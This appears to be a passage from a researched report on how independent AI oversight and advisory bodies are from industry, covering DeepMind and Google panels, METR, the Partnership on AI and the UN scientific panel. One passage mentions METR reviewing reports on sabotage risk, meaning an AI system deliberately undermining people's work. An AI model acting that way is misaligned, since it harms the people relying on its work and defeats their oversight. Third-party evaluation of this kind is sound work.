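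Bracken wanted the company to have to act on the panel's decisions, while Huppert valued the freedom to publish. A body can be fully independent without the authority Bracken wanted. It would have been hard for the panel to have both that authority and the freedom to publish, because a company's directors owe it loyalty and normally keep its secrets. Reviewers with directors' powers might have won more arguments inside DeepMind, but the public would have heard about fewer of those arguments.

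In its first report, the panel welcomed DeepMind's assurance that funding would be "an ongoing commitment". But in November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Google was disbanding the panel in April 2019, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, which credits The Wall Street Journal. Google had earlier discussed restructuring it. Members had reportedly questioned their access to information, the weight of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The panel had agreed its terms with a division of DeepMind, and those terms gave it little protection once Google took over the division.

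### Google's advisory council of 2019

Google had closed another body earlier that month. Kent Walker had announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. He ran global affairs, the division that took over DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) described the council as an independent body that would review the company's projects and plans.

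In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) named eight members of Google's council, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Members were to speak for themselves, not their institutions. The council would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and consider hard cases under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. According to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Walker wanted to see what agenda the members would set, so they might have had considerable say over what they discussed.

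Within a week of Google announcing the council, one person had declined the invitation and hundreds of Google employees had signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on gay and transgender people, Time reported. On April 4, nine days after the announcement and before the council's first meeting, Google ended it, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

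The dispute was about appointments. Google had chosen all eight members, so an objection to one of them was also an objection to Google's judgement, and no one else had the standing to defend the choice. Google could have removed James, which would have shown that a staff petition could unseat an adviser, or kept her and faced a long fight with employees. Closing the council avoided both. If several universities or professional societies had appointed the members, the council might have lost at most one member over the same dispute.

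### DeepMind's attempt to become more independent

Over the same period, DeepMind's leaders were trying to gain more independence from Google. In late April 2021 they told staff that they had failed after years of negotiation. The founders had proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. These details come from The Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the plans, as summarised in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind said it had "discussed and explored different structures" within Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that it still had operational autonomy.

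Google had a strong financial argument for keeping control of DeepMind. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and few owners would cover losses of that size while giving up control of what the money produced. The founders could have looked for other backers, but they would have struggled to find any who could provide as much money and computing power without wanting control in return.

DeepMind's future work would instead come under Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, which consisted mostly of senior Google executives. The Journal did not report the status of the 2014 ethics board, so it is unclear whether the contract Hodson described was still in force. But that contract was reportedly meant to keep DeepMind's most powerful technology out of Google's sole control, and this council could not do that.

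Without a new legal structure, DeepMind's autonomy depended heavily on particular people. In 2019 Hodson attributed part of Hassabis's leverage to his staff's loyalty and the sympathy of Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive. When Hassabis gave up his post in August 2026, Google did not appoint another DeepMind chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting directly to Sundar Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. DeepMind may well keep both, but it has no nonprofit structure to protect them if Google changes its position.

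### An association that does not claim independence

The Frontier Model Forum would fail almost any test of independence from industry, and it doesn't claim to be independent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The member companies fund and govern it.

This has some advantages. Competitors may describe a weakness in their models more frankly to each other than in front of critics or customers. Readers of the Forum's papers also know whose interests its members represent, which readers of a report from DeepMind's secret ethics board could not have known. The danger is that others will treat the Forum's work as neutral expertise, including when they look for the industry consensus that California's statute mentions. A legislator should treat a Forum paper like advice from any other trade association, which may be technically excellent and still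 favour the companies that pay for it.

### An evaluator that needs access

METR has a far stronger claim to independence. The nonprofit relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its reviews, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. No developer appoints its staff or can close it. But it cannot assess what happens inside a company without that company's help.

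Anthropic has given METR substantial help with its reviews. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine people's work. METR received internal documents and written answers to questions, and interviewed key employees. The documents included a complete copy of the report and a draft critique of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. For a February 2026 risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

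METR's access to such material is separate from its ability to publish about it. In a review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including how much the company had removed and whether METR agreed with its stated reasons. Readers who cannot see the missing text can therefore learn whether someone outside the company thinks the cuts were reasonable. This does not help with documents that Anthropic never showed METR, since neither METR nor its readers can judge an omission they don't know about.

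METR then ran a similar exercise as a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it.

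Assessing four companies together makes METR less dependent on any one of them. If Google declined to take part next time, METR could still report on the other three, and readers would notice Google's absence. But participation is voluntary, and a developer that disliked how it was treated could provide fewer documents without refusing outright. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, though its published opinions on a company's redactions suggest that it is willing to displease them.

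### Closing a body and leaving one

The table gives the six answers for each body. "Not public" means that neither Google nor DeepMind has published the answer.

| Body | Who pays | Who appoints | Who chooses subjects | Who controls evidence | Who can stop publication | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind ethics board, 2014 | Not public | Not public; the founders reportedly sat on it | Not public | Probably DeepMind | DeepMind kept its work confidential | Not public; a contract reportedly protected its role |
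| DeepMind Health panel, 2016 | DeepMind | DeepMind | The panel | DeepMind | Nobody; five days' notice for some work from 2018 | Google, in practice |
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Not public; presumably Google | Google | Partly the council, within Google's AI Principles | Google | Google, for the planned report | Google |
| DeepMind's proposed nonprofit structure | Probably Google | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Google refused to create it |
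| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies | Member companies together |
| METR | Donors | METR | METR, within the access it gets | The developer, for internal material | Nobody, for its conclusions; the developer can keep evidence confidential | METR |

If a company can close a body, the body's other protections last only as long as the company wants them to. The health panel had much better terms than the 2019 council, but Google ended both in the same month. Neither closure looks like punishment, because the council had not yet produced a finding that anyone could object to, and Google had absorbed the division that the health panel was set up to review. People who join such a body have reason to expect that it may not last, but there is no public evidence that Google closed either one to suppress a conclusion.

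All four cases also come from a single corporate group, and a failed council attracts more attention than one that works. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* counts Google's council among the failures but also cites Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta created that board and funded it through a trust. A company can therefore put a body it created partly beyond its control.

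These cases are a poor guide to bodies that a company merely joins. Google cannot dissolve the Partnership on AI, but it can resign, stop paying or withhold information. The harm this would do depends on how much Google contributes and whether other members would follow. An organisation with many modest funders could lose one and carry on. If it relied on a few large developers for money or prestige, its staff might drop a project at a hint that one of those developers might leave.

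Influence of that kind is also harder to detect than a closure. Reporters covered the end of Google's council the day it happened, but they may have nothing to cover if a company's representative talks a shared board out of commissioning a study. The representative would have to persuade the other directors, however, and at the Partnership on AI they come from nonprofits as well as other companies.

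## Equal seats for companies and nonprofits: the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI began as a project of the companies it now advises. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on September 28, 2016. The encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI* names Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind as the interim co-chairs. Earlier that year, Suleyman had recruited the reviewers for DeepMind's health division. An Apple executive joined the board in January 2017, and the Partnership now counts Apple among its founders.

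The founders recruited six directors from civil society, universities and philanthropy to serve alongside the six from companies. They also opened the membership, and UNICEF, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined in an early round (Digital Watch, *Partnership on AI expands and launches initiatives*). By 2024 the Partnership had 126 member organisations in 16 countries.

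### What the Partnership publishes

The Partnership's staff write guidance, reports and case studies. In 2025 they published guidelines on collecting demographic data, reports on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and a study of how developers document the effects of their models after release.

This guidance is not binding. The Partnership relies instead on organisations reporting on themselves, as with its framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered. Organisations that support the framework submit case studies, and in 2025 the Partnership drew lessons from those of 18 supporters. Google wrote one of the final three case studies. Outsiders can hold a company to its published account, but a company has little reason to volunteer a failure.

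Public authorities sometimes use the Partnership on AI's work, which can give it more weight than a voluntary document usually has. The Partnership says its study of post-release documentation was cited in a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its listed activities for 2025 include work on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

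### Where the money comes from

The Partnership on AI's most recent tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), covers 2024, when the Partnership had 28 employees and revenue of $9,023,889. Contributions made up $8,378,072 of that revenue, and most of the rest was rental income.

The filing does not separate company gifts from foundation grants, but the Partnership on AI stated in its annual report for 2025 that 53 percent of its revenue came from companies and 47 percent from philanthropy. If its 2025 revenue was about the same as in 2024, companies gave it a little under $5 million.

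The filing also contains a rough measure of how much the Partnership relies on large donors. American charities have to show that they have broad support, so they add up what each large donor gave above a threshold over five years. For the Partnership, the threshold was about $700,000. It received $33.3 million in contributions between 2020 and 2024, and $15.0 million of that, or 45 percent, was above the threshold. The filing doesn't name the donors, and some may be foundations, but a few organisations clearly provide much of the budget, and losing one would hurt the Partnership financially.

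The Partnership has also had smaller reserves to cover such a loss. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects its filings since 2017, and the table rounds their figures to the nearest $0.1 million.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year's end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
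| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The founding companies gave multi-year grants at the start, when the Partnership had few staff, and it built up a large surplus. It then spent more than it received in each of the next five years. At the end of 2018 it had enough to cover nearly two years of spending at the 2019 rate, but by the end of 2023 it had enough for only about ten months. Its managers so had more reason to worry about losing a donor in 2023 than in 2018, although nothing in the accounts shows that this worry affected their work.

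New philanthropic money somewhat reduces the Partnership's dependence on companies. In May 2026 the Partnership received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund of several philanthropies (Partnership on AI, 2026). That would pay for about three weeks of its work at its 2024 rate of spending.

### Rules on gifts, members and projects

Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out several rules the Partnership has adopted to limit what a company can get in return for its money. "Primary" corporate funding always counts as general support, so a company cannot attach it to a particular programme. Amazon, for example, could not offer its annual contribution on condition that the staff study warehouse robots and avoid facial recognition. The rule does not reduce the risk that a company will stop giving.

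Some corporate money is given for a specific purpose. In December 2024 Microsoft made a gift in honour of Horvitz, who had chaired the board until that year, to establish a fund for a new body of expert advisers. They would, among other things, "inform PAI's agenda-setting and impact" (Partnership on AI, 2024). The word "primary" presumably allows gifts like this one. Paying for advisers is different from choosing their advice, and no public evidence suggests that Microsoft tried to do so. But the rule exists to keep corporate funders from having undue influence on the agenda, and Microsoft paid for a group that advises on it.

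The Partnership sometimes discloses a funder's interest in its work. Partnership on AI's *Funding Disclosure*, attached to one of its studies, states that Apple contributes to the organisation and that an Apple employee sat on the board when the study came out.

Each company that joins the Partnership makes an annual charitable contribution. The board must approve every new partner, so directors could exclude a company with a poor record or a campaign group that had embarrassed several existing partners.

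Directors approve the Partnership's overall research and strategic framework, but they may not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. This limit protects the Partnership's findings better than its agenda. Suppose the staff want to study whether developers report accidents involving their models. The board must first approve a framework that includes accident reporting, and if the directors prefer to concentrate on AI in schools, the staff may never start the study. Once the study is under way, though, King cannot use her position as a director to remove a finding that Google reports too few accidents.

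Company employees can also take part in the drafting, despite the bar on directors. Partners contribute to projects, and the Partnership promises only that none of them will "individually dictate" the result. Its Enterprise AI Steering Committee, which works on how businesses should use AI, includes Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer. These employees bring experience that the staff lack. However, VentureBeat (2020) reported that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers could not tell whose experience had gone into them.

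### How equal seats work in a vote

The Partnership's bylaws include a parity rule, which requires equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofit organisations. The original board had twelve directors, six from each side. If a motion required a majority of the whole board, it would need seven votes, so neither side could pass it without at least one vote from the other. Either side could also block a motion if all six of its directors voted against it.

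Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* announced a plan to expand the board to 18 members over three years and to open the company seats to businesses other than the founders. The Partnership completed the expansion in 2024. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, a roster from before August 2025, lists 18 directors. Nine worked for companies: Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine came from universities, foundations, campaign groups, research organisations and the BBC. A majority would be ten, so neither group has one on its own, as was the case with twelve directors.

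However, the tax filing lists 19 voting members for 2024 but names only 18 directors from outside the staff. The nineteenth was probably the chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, whom an older roster lists alongside the directors. If so, ten votes would still be a majority, but she would have the deciding vote whenever the nine company directors opposed the nine nonprofit directors. The board also hires her and sets her pay.

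The public descriptions of the bylaws do not include the voting rule, though the Partnership provides its governing documents on request, according to the filing. The Partnership is legally based in California, where a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can normally decide, unless the bylaws require more. Under that rule, if all nine company directors attended a meeting and only four nonprofit directors did, the companies could pass a motion without a single nonprofit vote. A large company can also spare an executive for a meeting more easily than a small charity can spare its founder.

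The filing lists 17 of the 19 voting members as independent, but tax law defines the word narrowly. Roughly, directors are independent if they don't earn significant money from the charity or do business with it. A Microsoft employee can meet that definition however much Microsoft gives, so the figure doesn't measure whether directors are independent of the AI industry.

The two sides do not always have opposite interests. Intel sells chips, Capital One uses AI in banking, and Amazon and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers, so the company directors would often disagree with each other. An employer's classification can also change. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the six nonprofit directors in 2017 because he worked for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. On the later roster, the two sides are equal only if OpenAI's Brittany Smith counts as a company director.

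Equal board seats are most useful for preventing a takeover, since companies cannot use their votes to turn the Partnership into a lobby group if the nonprofit directors attend and vote together. Equal seats are less useful for getting companies to change. If the board deadlocks over whether to examine a practice that companies already follow, they can continue it. An equal power to block therefore helps the side that prefers the status quo more, and on questions about AI products that will often be the companies.

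Having equal numbers of seats also doesn't determine who chooses the nonprofit directors. A nominations committee manages appointments, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) chaired it when the Partnership announced the new bylaws. If the full board votes on candidates, as is common in charities, company directors help choose the people who are supposed to balance them. Company directors might prefer a critic who is easy to work with, and so might many nonprofit directors.

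### Helen King, Roslyn Docktor and the shared seat

The Partnership on AI announced the appointments of King, Docktor and Christina Colclough on August 14, 2025. Colclough founded the Why Not Lab and argues for workers' interests in the use of digital technology. The three replaced Ben Coppin of DeepMind, Francesca Rossi of IBM and William Covington of the University of Washington, whose terms had ended. Two company directors succeeded two others, so the balance between company and nonprofit seats did not change.

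Google and DeepMind share one seat, although the Partnership lists them as separate partners. This stops Alphabet, which owns both, from having two votes. The Partnership says the seat rotates each year, but its tax filings suggest that DeepMind has held it nearly all the time. The filings list Suleyman as a director in 2017 and 2018, Thore Graepel of DeepMind in 2019 and 2020, Greg Corrado of Google in 2021, and Coppin from 2022 to 2024. King's appointment kept the seat with DeepMind. The distinction matters less now that Google has integrated DeepMind more closely into the company.

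King has a reasonable background for this board. She trained as a computer scientist, worked in the games industry and had been at DeepMind for more than ten years. She sets the lab's strategy for developing and deploying AI responsibly. Docktor has testified before legislators as part of her policy work for IBM. In her statement on joining, she mentioned "decades advocating for policies that advance open technologies", an aim that also suits IBM's business.

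IBM's previous director was its global leader for responsible AI and AI governance, and its new director has a policy title. DeepMind appointed a responsibility executive in the same announcement. The difference in titles has no legal effect, because all directors have the same duties to the Partnership.

The directors' titles may matter more to how colleagues judge their comments. If the staff propose a guide to AI laws, everyone knows that Docktor is paid to promote IBM's view of such laws and can discount her comments accordingly. King's comments on a proposed safety test are harder to discount because her responsibility title makes her conflict of interest less obvious. She also knows far more than most directors about how a laboratory tests a model, so they have good reason to listen. But if she says a test is impractical, they may not be able to tell whether nobody could run it or Google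 would rather not pay for it, and she might not be entirely sure herself.

An executive's title is also a poor guide to whom they report to. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's director on the Partnership's board, is the company's chief responsible AI officer, but her office is part of the department that deals with governments. King has been in a similar position since Google moved her team to global affairs in 2026. The Partnership could ask its directors to report such changes, since a new reporting line can create a conflict of interest that did not exist when the board appointed them.

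The Partnership's conflict-of-interest policy may not cover staff proposals for guidance that would cost a director's employer money. According to the tax filing's summary, directors must disclose a financial interest when the board considers a transaction or arrangement, such as renting an office from a director's brother. The rule applies less clearly to proposed guidance, because the Partnership is not making a deal with anyone. The full policy may go further than the summary.

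King probably still holds the seat. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* names her as a new director, but it covers the year before her team's transfer, and neither Google nor the Partnership appears to have announced her departure since. It is less clear whether Docktor is still a director, because the report lists two new board members, King and Colclough, and does not mention Docktor. The omission may be an oversight, or she may have left soon after her appointment. If she left and IBM did not replace her, the companies would be one director short.

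### A chair from the BBC and a council of advisers

In 2026, the Partnership's tenth-anniversary year, the board appointed a chair from outside the founding companies. Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, took over from Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research. Horvitz of Microsoft had chaired the board before Holland, from 2017 until 2024. According to the Partnership on AI, the vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab.

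The change gives the founding companies less prominence. A chair usually has some say over what a board discusses and for how long, and Aythora's employer, the BBC, doesn't sell frontier models. But the BBC has its own interests, particularly in how AI companies use journalism. Some of the old leadership also remains. Holland became chair emeritus, and Natarajan, who had been Amazon's director, rejoined the board after moving to Capital One.

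The advisers funded by Microsoft's gift began work in October 2025 as the SAIGE Council. The Partnership on AI presented the council as a way to ensure that its work met "the highest standards of independence and rigor". Most of the 13 initial members were academics, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and the law professor Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore. Three worked for AI companies: OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts models built by others. The OpenAI member, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had earlier been Facebook's director on the Partnership's board. The Partnership's *SAIGE Council* page now lists him as having left OpenAI.

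The council could widen the Partnership's agenda. In May 2025, 22 experts met in Chicago to advise on the council's design and suggest neglected subjects. They raised AI's effects on children's and adults' thinking, jobs, the environment and power in different societies. The council then took up five areas, including labour and environmental impact. Companies that are building large data centres or selling software to replace office work might not have chosen those two.

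The council remains closely tied to the Partnership, however. Finlay chairs it, and the Partnership calls it an "internal advisor". It can recommend subjects, but the board still approves the strategic framework. The council is advising on the Partnership's next strategic plan and hopes to help write a public roadmap. Readers could see which of the council's recommendations the board had dropped, and ask why, only if the recommendations appeared separately from the plan.

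### Why Access Now left

The best-known complaint about the Partnership came from Access Now, an international digital rights organisation that resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member. When it joined, Access Now had written that ethical principles were only a first step and that governments also needed to enforce existing safeguards and create new binding ones. It hoped the Partnership would help create ways to hold companies to account.

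In its resignation letter, Access Now complained of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had found no sign that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It added that members disagreed too deeply for their joint work to be of much use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance and had concluded that the Partnership would never agree to one.

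The letter is good evidence that one active member thought it was wasting its time, but weaker evidence of corporate control. Access Now did not accuse any company of blocking a paper, threatening to withdraw money or pressuring the staff. It also gave no figures for the shrinking role of civil society, and more than half of the Partnership's members at the time were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups. Those groups could still have had little influence, but the letter describes this only in general terms.

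Facial recognition shows how companies could benefit without doing anything improper. Amazon and Microsoft, both founders, sold the technology. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members in 2020, had led or supported campaigns to ban it. The Partnership published an educational resource on facial recognition and took no position on whether anyone should use it. An organisation that seeks consensus between a product's sellers and opponents will probably take no position, which is easier for the sellers to accept than for the opponents.

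Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, answered the criticism in an interview with VentureBeat. She argued that changing industry practice takes time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As an example, she cited Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a deepfake detection challenge that the Partnership oversaw. She also believed that its work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name the participants. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect.

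The point about time was fair in 2020. The other examples do little to answer the complaint. A company can take part in a technical competition without giving up anything it wants, and outsiders can't check a claim about unnamed companies. Amazon and Microsoft did pause sales of facial recognition to US police that June, during nationwide protests, but they seem to have been responding to public pressure. The Partnership had no position on the issue and had not asked them to pause.

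### The critics who stayed

Many civil society groups did not follow Access Now. The partner list in the 2025 annual report includes the ACLU, the free-expression group Article 19, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of large technology companies. The ACLU also had a director on the board when King joined. These groups presumably see some value in membership, even if only the chance to question company staff in private.

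The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch belonged to the Partnership in 2020 but are missing from that list, which does not include reasons for departures. Organisations sometimes leave partnerships because of staff cuts or new priorities, so the absence of these three does not show that they also left in protest. But the Partnership has lost some of the members most likely to argue for a ban or a strict law.

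Guidance that cost a major funder money would be stronger evidence of independence than the membership list. The nearest documented case is the Partnership's clear opposition to algorithms that courts were already using to estimate whether a defendant was likely to reoffend or miss a trial. But these products were not an important business for the founding funders, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, so the position cost them little.

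The Partnership had done less on the power of large technology companies, a subject much closer to those companies' interests. In October 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had monopoly power. Lyons confirmed that month that the Partnership had neither published research nor formed a steering committee on AI's role in concentrating power among technology companies, though it did have a project on sharing the economic gains from AI more widely. The Partnership may have left the monopoly question to others because its staff was small and knew more about other subjects, or nobody may have thought it worth proposing to a board on which all four companies had a seat.

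## Company employees on UN bodies: personal experts and invited executives

DeepMind's seat on the Partnership on AI's board belongs to the company, so Helen King would presumably have to give it up if she left for a university. By contrast, the UN General Assembly appointed Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind by name to the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, and Google has no right to replace her with a colleague. In July 2026, a UN agency launched a commission on AI whose members include a more senior Google executive, James Manyika. Besides expertise, which the panel also looks for in its company members, the commission wants people who can make commitments on their companies' behalf.

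### What serving in a personal capacity changes

Unlike a delegate, an expert who serves in a personal capacity takes no instructions from her employer, and her agreement does not commit it to anything. Suppose a body is drafting a sentence that says companies' own safety tests are inadequate. An expert who agrees can support it even if her manager objects, while a delegate who privately agrees may still have to oppose it.

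She still works for him, though, and his say in her promotion can influence her even if he gives her no instructions, as it can with responsibility staff. Technology companies also commonly pay senior researchers partly in shares, but these are probably a weaker influence, because one sentence in a UN report will hardly move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet.

Her duty of confidentiality causes a different problem. She may know from unpublished tests that a published figure is badly out of date, but her contract stops her from telling the other members. She can keep quiet while they print the figure, or object without giving her real reason. A delegate may be more useful here, since the company that sent him can authorise him to disclose the result. An expert serving in a personal capacity is freer to give her own judgement than to share inside knowledge, which is one of the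 main reasons to include company employees. She can still contribute general experience, such as a sense of which published tests the big laboratories take seriously.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The scientific panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The members synthesise existing research and do not recommend policies. They may add shorter briefs on subjects they choose, but military AI is outside their remit.

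More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied through an open call in September and October 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint them for three years, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

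The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and criticized "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members. The second complaint has some merit. The selection criteria were public and included expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance, but they don't show why the UN chose one qualified applicant over hundreds of others.

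No company appointed any of the panel's members. The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation, so no more than two could have come from Google, but it doesn't limit the total number of company employees. According to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, eight of the 40 experts hold current posts at technology companies or consultancies.

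| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist; also a professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of Human-Centric AI |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer; also a professor of physics |
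| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
| Tuka Alhanai | Ghamut | Founding partner; also leads university research |

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on the panel, four members, presumably the first four in the table, have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Barral leads research and is not responsibility staff. Her published biography mentions imaging, robotics and a French government commission on generative AI, but no role in reviewing Google's releases. Tadesse's laboratory develops AI tools with governments and nonprofits. Neznamov's work is closer to King's, since he also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Russian state controls Sberbank, so he has ties to a government as well as a company. Ukraine, which abstained in the vote, raised a possible conflict of interest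 involving an expert nominated by Russia.

Counting current employees probably understates the panel's ties to industry. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before he moved to a research laboratory, Vukosi Marivate co-founded the start-up Lelapa AI, and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions. Their biographies don't show whether they still own shares. The professors' biographies also don't list research grants from companies, which pay for much of the work in this field.

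### What members promise and what they disclose

Panel members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, so they are subject to the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties* (2002). On taking up the role, each promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The July 1, 2026 press release announcing their first report went further and called them "independent of any government, company or institution". That description is hard to reconcile with Barral's employment at Google. She can truthfully promise to take no instructions from the company, but she cannot be independent of it in the ordinary sense of the word while it pays her salary.

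The panel's founding resolution required candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it has no rule on recusal. If Barral declared Alphabet shares on her disclosure form, readers of the panel's findings on Google would not know about them.

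The resolution is stricter about donations. It encourages companies, among others, to support the panel but requires contributions to be public. So far the panel has acknowledged money or help from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, the charitable fund of an eBay founder, but none from an AI company.

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that governments disagreed sharply about how much influence they should have over the panel, but widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies. Because they could not agree on detailed operating principles, they adopted a vague resolution. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to write the rules of procedure, including any on conflicts of interest. They had to start this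 work while also producing a report within months.

The European Union (2025) took a simpler approach for its own scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems. Barral, Tadesse and Nickel would have to change jobs to meet that condition.

### What the panel wrote about companies' own tests

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on July 1, four months after its first meeting. Although the panel included company employees, it criticized developers' influence over safety testing. It wrote that safety evaluation methods are "designed largely by the companies being evaluated", that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that without rigorous third-party assessment, the public largely depends on developers' goodwill. It also listed regulatory capture among the dangers of concentrating AI in a few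 companies.

These passages are good evidence that the eight company members did not keep unwelcome findings out, but weaker evidence that the members had no effect. At a United Nations briefing on the day of publication, the co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said that 40 people had written the report in about a month and a half. She said they had sought middle ground, and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result the minimum they all agreed on.

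Under such a procedure, any member who contests a finding makes it harder to include. A company researcher who knows of a flaw in a study could do this in good faith, and so could a sceptical professor. Readers see only the sentences that were kept. The preliminary report lists the 40 members at the front without assigning them to chapters, so readers also cannot tell whether Barral worked on safety testing, health or both. The report's disclaimer describes a less demanding standard of agreement than Ressa does. It claims a "broad consensus", which does not require every member to endorse every point.

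Governments seem to have had little direct control over the text. According to the panel's FAQ, the UN secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN approval. The UN's university employed the report's editors, but they answered to the panel on content. Governments could still end this arrangement in a review planned for 2027, when the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference.

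### The July critique

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests. It had named its donors but had not disclosed how much they gave, what conditions they attached or how much of the help was in kind. The researchers wrote that this was "not evidence of capture" and that they did not doubt the members' integrity, but they objected that the public had to take the panel's independence on trust.

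Publishing declarations would settle some questions that the biographies leave open, such as whether Wang still holds Alibaba shares. But private declarations are not unusual. As Tucker and colleagues acknowledge, the UN's climate panel also keeps its members' forms confidential, but it has a standing committee that reviews them. The AI panel has described a duty to disclose without explaining who examines the disclosures or what happens if one is worrying. That gap seems more serious than the confidentiality, since a competent committee could deal with a conflict that the public never heard about. The critics proposed both published declarations and a committee, among other remedies.

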